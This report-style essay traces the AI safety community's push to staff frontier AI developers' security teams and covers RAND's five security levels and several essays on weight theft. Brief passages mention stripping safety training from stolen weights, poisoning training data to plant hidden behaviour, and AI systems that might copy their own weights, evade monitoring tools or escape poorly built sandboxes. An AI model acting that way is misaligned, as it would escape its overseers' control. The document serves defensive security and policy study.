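# The AI safety community's push to build information security expertise

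## Information security, AI developers and the community that linked them

Since about 2019, a loose network of people who worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence has tried to move more security specialists into the companies that build it. They argued that these companies held something worth stealing and defended it poorly. They wrote essays, gave career advice, paid for training and ran courses, and some took security jobs. It is unclear how much this effort helped staff the security teams of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

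### Information security and its jobs

Information security, or infosec, means protecting information and computer systems from people who have no right to read, use, alter or destroy them. *INFOSEC*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three goals: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (the people entitled to use it can do so). Most of the worry about AI developers' security concerns confidentiality, which fails when someone steals a model. Integrity matters too, because an attacker who slips bad examples into the training data can teach a model hidden behaviour.

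In a small company, one person may do all the security work, while larger teams divide it. Security engineers build and run protections such as login systems, encryption keys and the rules on which machines may connect to each other. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of standard security roles. The closest match on it is the "cybersecurity implementer", who develops, deploys and operates security systems.

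Detection and response staff watch for intruders and deal with the ones they find. In Anthropic's advert for a *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*, for example, the engineer writes automated rules that flag suspicious activity, leads investigations into anything from outside attacks to disloyal employees, and takes turns on call. Anthropic offered a base salary of $300,000 to $405,000 and asked for at least five years in this kind of work or three in software engineering, which someone fresh from a security course would not have.

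Penetration testers attack systems with the owner's permission to find vulnerabilities before real attackers do. A red team does this on a larger scale, simulating a particular adversary's entire attack, which can include tricking employees or walking into the building. Governance and compliance staff write the security policies, check that the company follows them, and show auditors and regulators that it meets the relevant laws and standards. The chief information security officer (CISO) oversees all of them and, in ENISA's description, manages the organisation's security strategy and its implementation.

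### Model weights and what a thief gains

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on thousands of specialised chips until the model's output is good. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of a frontier model's weights at terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

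Someone who steals a model avoids nearly all the cost of developing it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates up to July 2026, puts the growth in training costs since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold. These figures exclude most development spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

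RAND listed two things the thief would still need. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which is a much smaller secret that the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Anyone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's control. Customers normally reach a model over the internet, so the company can screen each request, log it, refuse it or close the account. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The copy keeps the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team before running the nonprofit Palisade Research, described a test of this in a talk, *AI companies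 are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). His group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. The test shows how cheaply anyone who holds the weights can do this, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a stripped model could do, because Llama 2, as Ladish acknowledged, was not very capable.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which leaves nothing to protect. If unpublished weights leak, the leak is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. RAND counted at least one such leak, and arguably two, involving models among the most capable of their time, citing press coverage of Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

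Attackers may target the methods and know-how behind a model as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect them. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and someone can give it away in a short conversation. Specialists at the study's workshop ranked human sources as the most serious threat, including employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences. Defending against this threat takes people who understand spies and insiders as well as people who configure servers.

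### RAND's five security levels

The security a company needs depends on who is trying to attack it. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation, and defines a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales. The table gives one kind of attacker for each level, and the sizes are rough upper limits.

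| Level | An attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | A criminal hacking syndicate | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
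| SL4 | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | A leading state pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5. SL3 also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have little money but already have access. SL5 sets a weaker standard of protection than SL1. A system at SL1 can "likely" stop its attackers, while someone could plausibly claim that a system at SL5 stops most of its attackers. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

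The measures listed for each level include staffing. For SL1, RAND asked only for a basic ability to respond to incidents and advised companies to rely on existing security products. At SL2, qualified people must be available at all times. At SL3, the team needs first-hand experience of "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups that may stay in a network undetected for years. At SL4, it needs more of that experience, the skill to find unreported software flaws, and enough authority to resist pressure from the rest of the company. A developer that aims for the upper levels therefore cannot reach them just by hiring beginners.

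These lists are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### The AI safety community and how it could steer careers

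The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advisers and forum writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Career choice matters a great deal to EA members, since a working life is one of the biggest things most people have to give. Members meet at conferences and write for one another on the EA Forum, a public website. An essay there can reach programmers and scientists who are open to changing jobs for moral reasons and whom an ordinary recruiter would struggle to find.

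Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a main funder of AI safety work. It can support people financially while they change careers, pay for workshops, or fund organisations that go on to hire. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to have a social impact, and now focuses mostly on AI. It reviews career paths and recommends some of them, runs a job board, and talks to people one to one.

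The two organisations' efforts overlap. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI security*, points readers to Coefficient Giving for funding to switch careers. In 2019, some staff at both organisations had access to the form people used to register an interest in security work. The 2026 review also expands the job beyond preventing theft: 80,000 Hours wants security specialists to help contain AI systems that might copy their own weights elsewhere or evade the tools that monitor them.

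These bodies could enlarge the pool of applicants and make introductions, but developers chose whom to hire for their security teams. Much of the experience developers asked for had to come from ordinary employers such as large technology companies. The talent pipeline is the whole route from advice or a grant, through training and experience, to a security job.

### Counterfactual impact

Effective altruists judge a career by its counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose an AI developer has one opening for a detection engineer and two applicants, Ana and Ben. Of ten intrusions in a year, Ana would catch nine and Ben would catch eight. If the company hires Ana, her counterfactual impact in that job is one more intrusion caught, because Ben would have caught the other eight. If Ben had not applied and the job would otherwise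 have stayed empty, her impact would be all nine.

Much of the case for security careers depends on how hard the posts are to fill, because a shortage of good applicants raises the value of each extra one. Zabel and Muehlhauser, two Open Philanthropy staff members, made the case for these careers in 2019. They argued that a member of an AI developer's security team could do a lot of good if they were better than the person who would otherwise have the job, or understood the AI safety problem better.

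The same reasoning applies to the advice. If Ana would have applied without reading an essay or receiving a grant, neither added anything to her nine intrusions. A list of community members in security jobs overstates what the community's efforts achieved, unless all of them would otherwise have done something else. The list can also understate the effect of those efforts, since someone persuaded by an essay may never mention it.

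### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- February 2018: Open Philanthropy begins looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funds.
- 2019: Zabel and Muehlhauser publish *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the EA Forum. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, a risk of harm on a worldwide scale.
- 2022: Ladish, then at Anthropic, and the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim publish an essay on the same forum about the problems that information security might help solve.
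- April 2023: 80,000 Hours promotes the field in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.
- 2024: RAND publishes *Securing AI Model Weights*, after an interim version in 2023.
- April 2026: Anthropic delays the release of its Mythos model, citing severe cybersecurity risks.
- May 2026: Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a first version of a standard for data centres that would meet RAND's highest level.
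- July 2026: RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels from weights to know-how.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the push worked, and each has limits. Essays give reasons to expect theft, and readers can test the reasoning, but the essays don't show whether anyone was hired as a result. People who tried to recruit security staff can report how their own searches went, though some were unusual employers whose difficulties a large developer might not share. Training programmes and funders know how many people they taught or paid, but not what those people would have done otherwise. Career histories show where a security chief worked before but rarely why they moved, and headcounts show a team's growth without its cause. Results such as a new security standard or a failed break-in are the closest to what the push was meant to achieve, but they are also the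 hardest to trace to anyone's choice of career. Many of the people who can give evidence took part in the push themselves, so they saw it from the inside but also had reason to hope that it had worked.

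## The 2019 argument for security careers

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser posted *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on 20 June 2019, according to the EA Forum's *Information security* page. Both worked on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) at Open Philanthropy, which had spent more than a year looking for a security expert without success. They drew on their experience there but did not present the essay as Open Philanthropy's official position. Staff at OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and several research institutes gave feedback on it, as did Jeffrey Ladish.

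### Earlier versions of the worry

Open Philanthropy had been thinking about the theft of AI systems for several years. In May 2016 its staff discussed the problem with Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula, two technologists at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, took part. The meeting notes, published as *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), contain several parts of the later argument. According to the notes, a program that communicates freely with the internet would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to protect from theft, and even one on an isolated machine would be hard to protect from the most resourceful attackers. An AI firm would probably need about ten years to build adequate defences against expert thieves, and it should hire top specialists for an in-house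 team. 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) begins with Karnofsky on why the future of humanity could depend on information security.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made security a condition of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017 and published by the institute in 2022, lists what a responsible project would need. Its security would be "adequate" if a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without a special effort. Staff would pass vetting like that for a government clearance, and the code would run on isolated machines in a guarded room.

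Zabel and Muehlhauser turned this kind of worry into advice for individuals.

### The premises and the conclusion

Zabel and Muehlhauser did not number their steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. As AI improves, states and other skilled attackers will try to steal the leading projects' technology.
2. Theft would make a catastrophe more likely, because it could put powerful AI in careless or malicious hands and because it could make races between developers more dangerous.
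3. Highly skilled and experienced security teams can prevent some of this theft.
4. Unless someone makes a deliberate effort, those teams will have too few people who care about catastrophic risk.
5. So some people who do care about it, and who have the aptitude, should look seriously at training in security.

The fourth premise matters only if caring about catastrophe changes how someone does the job. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it would. They expected recruits with this concern to focus more on state attackers and on problems peculiar to very advanced AI, and to be more willing to take unusual jobs that would do little for an ordinary security career. Once inside an AI project, they could also push for more work on preventing accidents.

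### Theft by careless or malicious actors

Suppose a cautious developer builds a system that is dangerous unless its operators spend months on precautions. A thief could skip those precautions and use the system before the developer does. This risk depends on the theft succeeding and on the thief being less careful than the developer.

Yudkowsky held an extreme version of this view. He expected a period of at least a year when anyone with an AGI's code could remove its safeguards and run it at full power, but nobody could yet use an AGI safely to stop others from causing a disaster. If the code leaked to several intelligence agencies during that period, he thought the world would very probably end, because at least one agency's leaders would misjudge the danger and each agency would fear the others. Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument works even if thieves are, on average, only somewhat more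 reckless than the developers they steal from.

### Races between developers

The other mechanism can operate even if nobody steals anything. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend six months testing a new system for safety. If its secrets are safe, it can finish the tests and still be first. If it expects the rival to steal the system in the second month, it is tempted to skip the remaining tests, because the rival could use the system while they are still under way. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that a project's leaders will be more willing to run extensive checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology during them.

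Allan Dafoe, who led an AI governance research group at Oxford, had set out the underlying logic a year earlier in *AI Governance* (2018). He wrote that if close races are more dangerous than races with a clear leader, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. But he left open whether a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous, and cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

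Later papers on races between states describe ways good security could add to the danger. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), cyberattacks, or the threat of them, can keep a leading country from rushing ahead and make a large lead harder to achieve. They would no longer restrain a country that could reliably block them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for a US government project to build AI far beyond human ability. If espionage works, America's adversaries may keep pace with the project, and if it doesn't, they may resort to military force. These objections apply most clearly to a national project with a military rival. They are weaker against the claim about a company deciding how long to test its product, because a company has little reason to fear a military attack by a competitor.

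*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Security teams exist to keep secrets, so a developer that follows the 2019 advice will have to decide which information outsiders still need.

### Evidence and judgement behind the premises

Four months after the essay appeared, 80,000 Hours put its argument to Bruce Schneier, a security expert from outside the community. Robert Wiblin, an interviewer for the organisation's podcast, had contacted Schneier because of the essay. Their conversation, Wiblin and Harris's *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States* (2019), is relevant to several of the essay's premises.

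Zabel and Muehlhauser claimed that states would target AI projects, but they cited no attack on an AI developer. They wrote that, as far as they knew, this view was common among people who had studied advanced AI for several years, though those people disagreed about the details. There was indirect evidence, since states were known to steal other valuable technology. Eckersley had pointed to China's theft of American weapons plans, and Schneier recalled that both Chinese hackers and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into Google. But AI developers had fewer secrets in 2019 than they have now. Dafoe had written a year earlier that researchers did basic AI work in the open, and Wiblin told Schneier that DeepMind published basically everything. The claim was therefore partly a forecast, which proved correct, that developers would have secrets worth stealing.

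Later role-playing exercises offer some support. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games. The race was imagined, so the players' moves are evidence about what people expect states to do.

The premise that theft makes catastrophe more likely rests almost entirely on models and on analogies with earlier arms races. Nobody has seen a stolen AGI deployed, or compared otherwise similar AI races with and without good security.

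Schneier thought skilled teams could help, within limits. He said that attack is easier than defence and that an agency like the NSA can get into a particular computer if it wants to. But attackers have limited budgets and many targets, so each increase in the work required deters some of them. He thought years of effort had made Google secure against most attacks by states. He also expected AI models to leak eventually, and thought companies would stay safe by moving fast rather than by guarding "the secret pile". If he was right, a good security team can only delay the loss of a model. A delay would still be useful on Zabel and Muehlhauser's account, because a developer mainly needs its lead to last until the safety checks are finished.

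Only the scarcity premise rested on first-hand evidence, Open Philanthropy's own failed search, though the role it was trying to fill was unusual. The 2016 notes suggest that AI developers might have more success hiring. Google, Facebook and Microsoft had all recruited good security staff, and an AI firm's mission might attract candidates who would turn down a bank. Such a firm could build an excellent team from people with no interest in global catastrophic risk.

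A commenter on the essay who had once tried to hire a security officer questioned whether the shortage of security experts was a reason to train new ones. The commenter suspected that becoming good at security by choosing it as a career is much harder than becoming good at machine learning that way, so it might be worth persuading established security experts to care about catastrophic risk, as well as training people who already did. The commenter also said that many security people thought effective altruists were wrong about these risks. Schneier, for example, strongly encouraged people to enter the field, but "not because you're worried about the Terminator, but because you're worried about the iPhone." He believed that solving today's security problems would also solve most of the future ones.

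The conclusion would fail if developers had nothing that a state wanted badly enough to steal, or if defenders could not even delay a determined state. It would also fail if thieves were as careful as their victims and the fear of theft did not make anyone work faster. Finally, it would fail if ordinary hiring produced security teams just as good as those with recruits from the AI safety community. This last possibility is the most serious problem for the argument, because developers have commercial reasons to hire the best people they can find.

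### Other uses for security expertise

Zabel and Muehlhauser named several uses for security expertise beyond guarding AI projects. Some researchers thought that security professionals' way of thinking would help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Others expected AI to change the world first by automating cyberattacks and cyberdefence, perhaps one more than the other. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, had also asked in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* whether AI would help defenders on a similar timescale to hackers. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that people who understood both security and catastrophic risk would be especially good at investigating that question.

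They also suggested that cryptography could support agreements between AI projects or between states. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power they use to train AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want inspectors to see its code. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so in principle a country could prove that it had stayed under the limit and keep its models secret. Secure multi-party computation, another technique on their list, allows several parties to calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Zabel and Muehlhauser credited Brundage with much of the thinking behind this idea. They presented it as a possible line of research, since the methods an agreement would need might not exist yet.

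Their remaining example was biosecurity. A scientist who studies defences against dangerous pathogens may find gaps and write them down so that someone can fix them. If a hostile government steals the notes, it has a list of weaknesses. Zabel and Muehlhauser called such notes an information hazard, and said that worries about information hazards were already hampering research by Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded. They had the impression that many national security specialists in biosecurity believed some states were running bioweapons programmes. States are also the attackers most capable of sophisticated hacking.

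Schneier rejected much of this concern. When Wiblin asked whether an expert biologist should keep a dangerous idea private, Schneier answered that secrecy would probably gain two or three weeks, because someone else would soon think of the same thing. He thought that coming up with ideas was easy and carrying them out was hard. His argument is a good reason not to worry much about lists of imagined disasters, but a weaker reason to be relaxed about laboratory methods, because a stolen method helps someone carry out an idea.

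### The training advice and its hedges

The essay mainly addressed people who already had a technical background and could learn security fairly quickly. Zabel and Muehlhauser also wanted them to be discreet and comfortable with confidential work for long periods. Their best guess was that such people should train in a top industry team, for example at Google or another large technology company, or "maybe" at a government agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ.

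That "maybe" reflected a disagreement. One commenter with security experience expected junior government jobs to offer less flexibility and poorer mentoring, and recommended specialist security firms such as Trail of Bits and NCC Group. The commenter wanted beginners to learn how to attack systems, respond to real threats and get non-technical colleagues to follow security rules. One of the essay's two authors mostly agreed, but thought government workers with a high security clearance might learn classified facts about how to repel state hackers.

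Readers who trained but never found a job related to catastrophic risk would still have a valuable skill. Zabel and Muehlhauser had heard that talented security experts could choose among many interesting jobs paying six or seven figures a year. This fallback makes retraining less risky for the individual, but work such as protecting an online shop has no direct effect on AI, so the fallback doesn't show that a security career reduces catastrophic risk.

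The authors expected the training to be very challenging, mainly for technical reasons, and did not know what it would involve or how many people would complete it. They had done little research into the best route. The number of directly relevant jobs was also uncertain, and one of the authors told a commenter that this had been the main objection in earlier conversations. They advised people to switch only if they could accept the risk of not finding such a job within a couple of years. Because of these doubts, they recommended exploring the path further but did not firmly endorse it.

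The community's interest in cybersecurity later grew. In *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a mentor to effective altruists in IT careers describes often being asked how to retrain in the field. The mentor replied that too many cybersecurity specialists would not be ideal either, and that work on AI risk also needs people who know technology and infrastructure more generally.

### The immediate response

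The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in *EA Forum Prize winners for June 2019* that the essay had won first place and $999. A critic objected that the essay had contributed little to intellectual progress, read more like an organisation's announcement, and would have attracted little notice if someone outside Open Philanthropy had written it. One of the judges replied by praising career profiles about opportunities few people had considered, especially in fields that might employ many effective altruists. The critic later partly withdrew the point about Open Philanthropy. Zabel and Muehlhauser asked CEA to give the money to a charitable fund, because Open Philanthropy did not allow its grantmakers to accept money from groups it financed. The prize therefore shows approval from within the same network, and is little evidence of what security professionals thought of the argument.

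The essay's recruitment form was a Google form that people could see only with a Google account. One annoyed reader pointed out that security experts often care about privacy and might give up at that point, and pasted the questions into the comments for anyone put off by the requirement.

The clearest evidence that the essay changed anyone's career is a short comment from a Google employee. The employee wrote that the essay had "caused" them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer, starting the following Tuesday. Because the employee named the essay as the cause, the comment is better evidence of counterfactual impact than most career histories. But it is a single case, and the move was temporary and within a company that already had a large security staff. Another reader later addressed the engineer as Taymon and asked how the change had gone and where they had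 ended up, but nobody answered in the thread.

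## Essays warning that AI developers were poorly secured

The 2019 essay argued that AI developers would need excellent security teams, but it contained little about their existing defences. Between 2022 and 2024, people closer to the developers wrote about those defences. Most of these writers had ties to Anthropic: Jeffrey Ladish worked on its security team, Nova DasSarma was responsible for its computer systems, and Holden Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was its president. They knew this young company well, but based their arguments about other developers mostly on public facts and break-ins elsewhere.

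### Attack surface and a list of past breaches

In 2022 Ladish and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, posted an essay on the EA Forum as a sequel to Zabel and Muehlhauser's. Ladish had been a security engineer and led security at a cryptocurrency company. Heim had trained in computer engineering but had never held a full-time security job. They did not speak for their employers, and the essay relied on public evidence, although Ladish had inside knowledge of Anthropic's defences.

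It mainly added a description of a developer's attack surface, all the places where an intruder could try to get in. Its example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose paper had 31 authors. Each developer of such a model has a laptop and some access to the model. Other machines collect and clean data, train and test the model, and serve it to customers. Nearly all these machines run software that the company did not write, such as the Linux kernel, the more than 20 million lines of code at the core of a common operating system. An intruder might hide malicious code in a browser plugin, exploit a badly configured cloud account, or persuade a help desk to reset someone's password.

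This part of the argument follows from how companies build models, so readers can check it without inside knowledge. It shows that there were many possible ways to break in, but not how many of them any particular company had failed to secure.

Ladish and Heim thought that keeping ordinary criminals out of an AI project would be difficult, and that keeping a state out would take an extraordinary effort. They expected states to want AI for its military uses and commercial value, and perhaps because those states saw AGI itself as a strategic technology. They cited as a precedent Chinese hackers who had targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. They pointed out that a state acts on its own beliefs about a model's value, so it may steal one it overvalues or ignore one it undervalues. They extended the warning to suppliers of chips, software and computing power, because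 hackers often reach a well-guarded target through a supplier.

To judge how hard the defence would be, they looked at comparable cases with known outcomes. One was Pegasus, spyware sold to governments by the Israeli company NSO Group, which could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. Developing such an attack cost millions of dollars. Another was the 2020 hijacking of Twitter accounts, including those of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The hackers, probably teenagers, tricked a few employees into revealing their login details. The most recent was the theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia in early 2022 by Lapsus$, a group whose members may also have been mostly teenagers.

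Ladish and Heim chose these cases because the attackers had succeeded, so the list can't show how often well-defended companies are breached. Successful defences and undetected thefts rarely make the news. But the Twitter and Nvidia cases show that attackers with few resources sometimes breached large technology companies, and a state would not need its best methods against a developer with similar weaknesses.

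In the essay, Ladish and Heim first recommended cheap measures such as up-to-date software, encrypted messages and stronger login checks, then staff training and background checks. They also wanted alignment researchers to learn the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail.

### DasSarma on what a developer could do

DasSarma gave an interview to 80,000 Hours on 31 March 2022, when she was Anthropic's lead systems architect and responsible for its information security. When her interviewer, Wiblin, suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop a well-funded adversary from stealing data, she answered that this was "kind of right". She thought attackers succeeded most often through social methods, by befriending an employee at a party, talking their way into the building and plugging a USB stick into a computer. Any employee who connects to the office network would do,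 however junior.

She was more specific than Ladish and Heim about possible defences. A company can limit who has direct access to the weights. If all its staff are in San Francisco, it can raise an alarm when someone in Omaha tries to open a file. It can encrypt old copies of a model and store them where they take hours to retrieve. Each measure makes research slower or less convenient, and she was well placed to judge by how much because she ran a developer's systems. The strictest option was a sealed room like those the US military uses for secret software, where staff cannot bring in outside devices and must keep their own copy of every code library they need. She did not think a company could serve customers online from such a room, though it could adopt parts of the arrangement.

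Ladish and Heim thought good security practices could have reduced the damage from the attack on Nvidia or at least made the attack much more expensive, but DasSarma thought a company of that size probably could not have prevented it. She also doubted that a thief would gain much, because turning the designs into chips takes rare engineers and factories, and Nvidia would have moved on to newer designs by the time the copies were ready. The theft of a finished model is worse for the victim in this respect, because the thief can run it on chips already on the market.

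When Wiblin asked about past thefts of machine-learning models, she could not think of any, and added that any victims had kept quiet. Without an example to draw on, even the person in charge of a developer's security was reasoning from attacks on other industries in 2022.

One of DasSarma's worries was that AI models could escape. Researchers test models that write computer code by running that code, which they should do in a sandbox, a closed environment from which a program cannot reach anything else. She said that the industry's standard setup for these tests had poor sandboxing, and that nobody should let a new model run arbitrary code with network access.

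### Karnofsky's case for priority

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky’s four part playbook for dealing with AI*, Karnofsky argued that security was one of the four things most likely to make the arrival of powerful AI go well. The other three were alignment research, standards and monitoring, and a successful AI company that is careful about risk.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that almost all of the many ways he had imagined the future going well required that nobody malicious steal the weights. Because a thief can retrain a model, theft is bad whether the main danger is AI with its own goals, people using AI to build weapons, or something more exotic. People who disagree about which it is can therefore still agree about security. In another interview in the same compilation, Wiblin suggested that strict security rules for frontier models could unite national security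 officials with people worried about extinction, and the guest, Tantum Collins, agreed. Karnofsky wanted minimum security standards to be a condition of any licence to train frontier models, and said that governments should arguably treat every AI model as top secret.

The argument rests on scenarios, and Karnofsky said that he was not an expert on security. In a February 2023 Cold Takes post, *What AI companies can do today to help*, he disclosed that his wife owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours noted that its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had co-founded. He has since joined Anthropic, and he discusses his work there in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Strict licensing might suit an established developer better than a newcomer, so his interest is relevant to the policy, though it does not affect the point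 about retraining.

The blog post advised companies to invest more in security than commercial incentives required. Adequate systems could take years to build, so Karnofsky wanted companies to hire people both to handle everyday security and to experiment with unusual setups that might become necessary later. He wrote that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each of his recommendations, beyond what profit alone would justify, though he did not name any. His complaint was therefore that developers were doing too little for what was coming, not that they were neglecting security altogether.

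### Ladish's estimates and the incentive problem

Ladish returned to the subject in February 2024 with a talk at a conference for effective altruists. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put numbers on the problem:

- **Current security:** most AI labs stood somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, good enough against most opportunistic attackers but not against well-resourced criminals or states.
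- **Time:** the research and development needed for SL5 might take as long as five years.
- **Cost:** SL5 might take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division.

Ladish called the first figure an informed guess. He had left Anthropic in 2022, when he was one of its two part-time security staff, and he said that people in the audience had more experience of defending AI companies. The five-year figure came from RAND's interim report, and he did not feel informed enough to judge whether it was right. He described the third of a budget as a guess that was not well calibrated. His views were also not independent of RAND's, since he had talked to the people who wrote the report and said that they had influenced him a lot. RAND thanked Heim and Karnofsky for their contributions to the final version. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than if they had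 reached their views separately.

He also had new examples of theft by states. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China stole many of the plans. The attackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used them to get into others. Chinese hackers also took 22 million personnel records, including applicants' answers to security clearance questions. CIA officers posing as diplomats were missing from those records, which gave them away. In both cases the victim had strong reasons to protect the information, but that was not enough to prevent the theft.

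Ladish's most important addition was to explain why developers would stop short of SL5. He thought the desire to protect valuable property might get companies to SL3, or in some cases SL4. But suppose two rival developers each have $9 billion to spend. If one puts a third into security, it has $6 billion left for researchers and chips, while a rival that spends little on security has nearly all of its $9 billion. The cautious company may fall behind. If a thief then takes the rival's better model, the cautious company's spending has done little to protect the world. Each company pays the full price of its own security, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else and depends on what the other companies do. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons.

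He concluded that developers would not reach SL5 without heavy government involvement, partly because they could not fully test their defences themselves. A company normally tests its defences by paying professionals to attack them, but those professionals cannot plant a spy among the staff or break into an outside supplier, as a state can. He thought governments had the best attackers and technology companies the best defenders, so he wanted them to form a partnership, though he had no clear plan for one. He was also quite worried about giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology.

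The incentive argument requires less inside knowledge than the estimates do, and it holds even if the true cost is well below a third. It would be weaker if a law bound every developer or if customers refused to buy from insecure companies. Voluntary promises have weakened it less. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, later pointed out that all the companies' safety policies explicitly allow for abandoning their security plans. It judged that neither Anthropic nor its competitors seemed on track to stop states from stealing weights by 2027.

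### The objection that states will get in anyway

Several readers of the 2022 essay doubted that better security could stop the most capable attackers. One thought developers could make themselves too hard a target for most hackers, but saw no way to keep the best-resourced states from at least stealing source code, since such a state can recruit an employee or tamper with a supplier's product. The reader expected that treaties or deterrence would be needed to stop those states. A co-author replied that the question was open and worth answering, because many plans for making AI safe would also fail if securing AGI development was impossible.

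In the interview that 80,000 Hours republished, Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which is still very little to China. Karnofsky replied that security was not all or nothing. He argued that a difficult operation gives attackers more chances to make mistakes, and they may fail several times before they succeed, losing months each time. They are also more likely to get caught, which matters if the victim's government is prepared to punish theft.

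How much it helps to delay a theft depends on the danger. If a developer produces a much better model every six months and a theft takes eight, the developer keeps its lead. But a stolen model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after the developer has moved on. Karnofsky's reply therefore answers worries about races better than worries about misuse.

Wiblin also asked whether partial security might give false comfort. Karnofsky thought the opposite more likely, because a large team of excellent security people could tell the company that its model was not safe. He said the suggestion to stop training models that nobody could protect would work only if the whole world agreed to it and kept to it. DasSarma had similarly said a year earlier that companies find capable models very tempting to build, so someone should work on the defences anyway. DasSarma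 added that a team that notices a theft in progress has a better chance of containing it.

### Espionage as a calming influence

The reader who expected treaties or deterrence to restrain the strongest states also pointed out that spying sometimes makes the world safer. A developer that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners, and states could use spies to check whether others are keeping to a treaty. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm.

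Mathematical models of technology races give this idea some support. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that under some conditions a close race is safer than a lopsided one, because a hostile rival that is far behind may see reckless speed as its only chance. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger is greatest when hostile competitors are close together and know one another's progress. The models differ on how a large lead affects safety, but in both of them hostility increases the danger, and finding a spy is likely to increase hostility.

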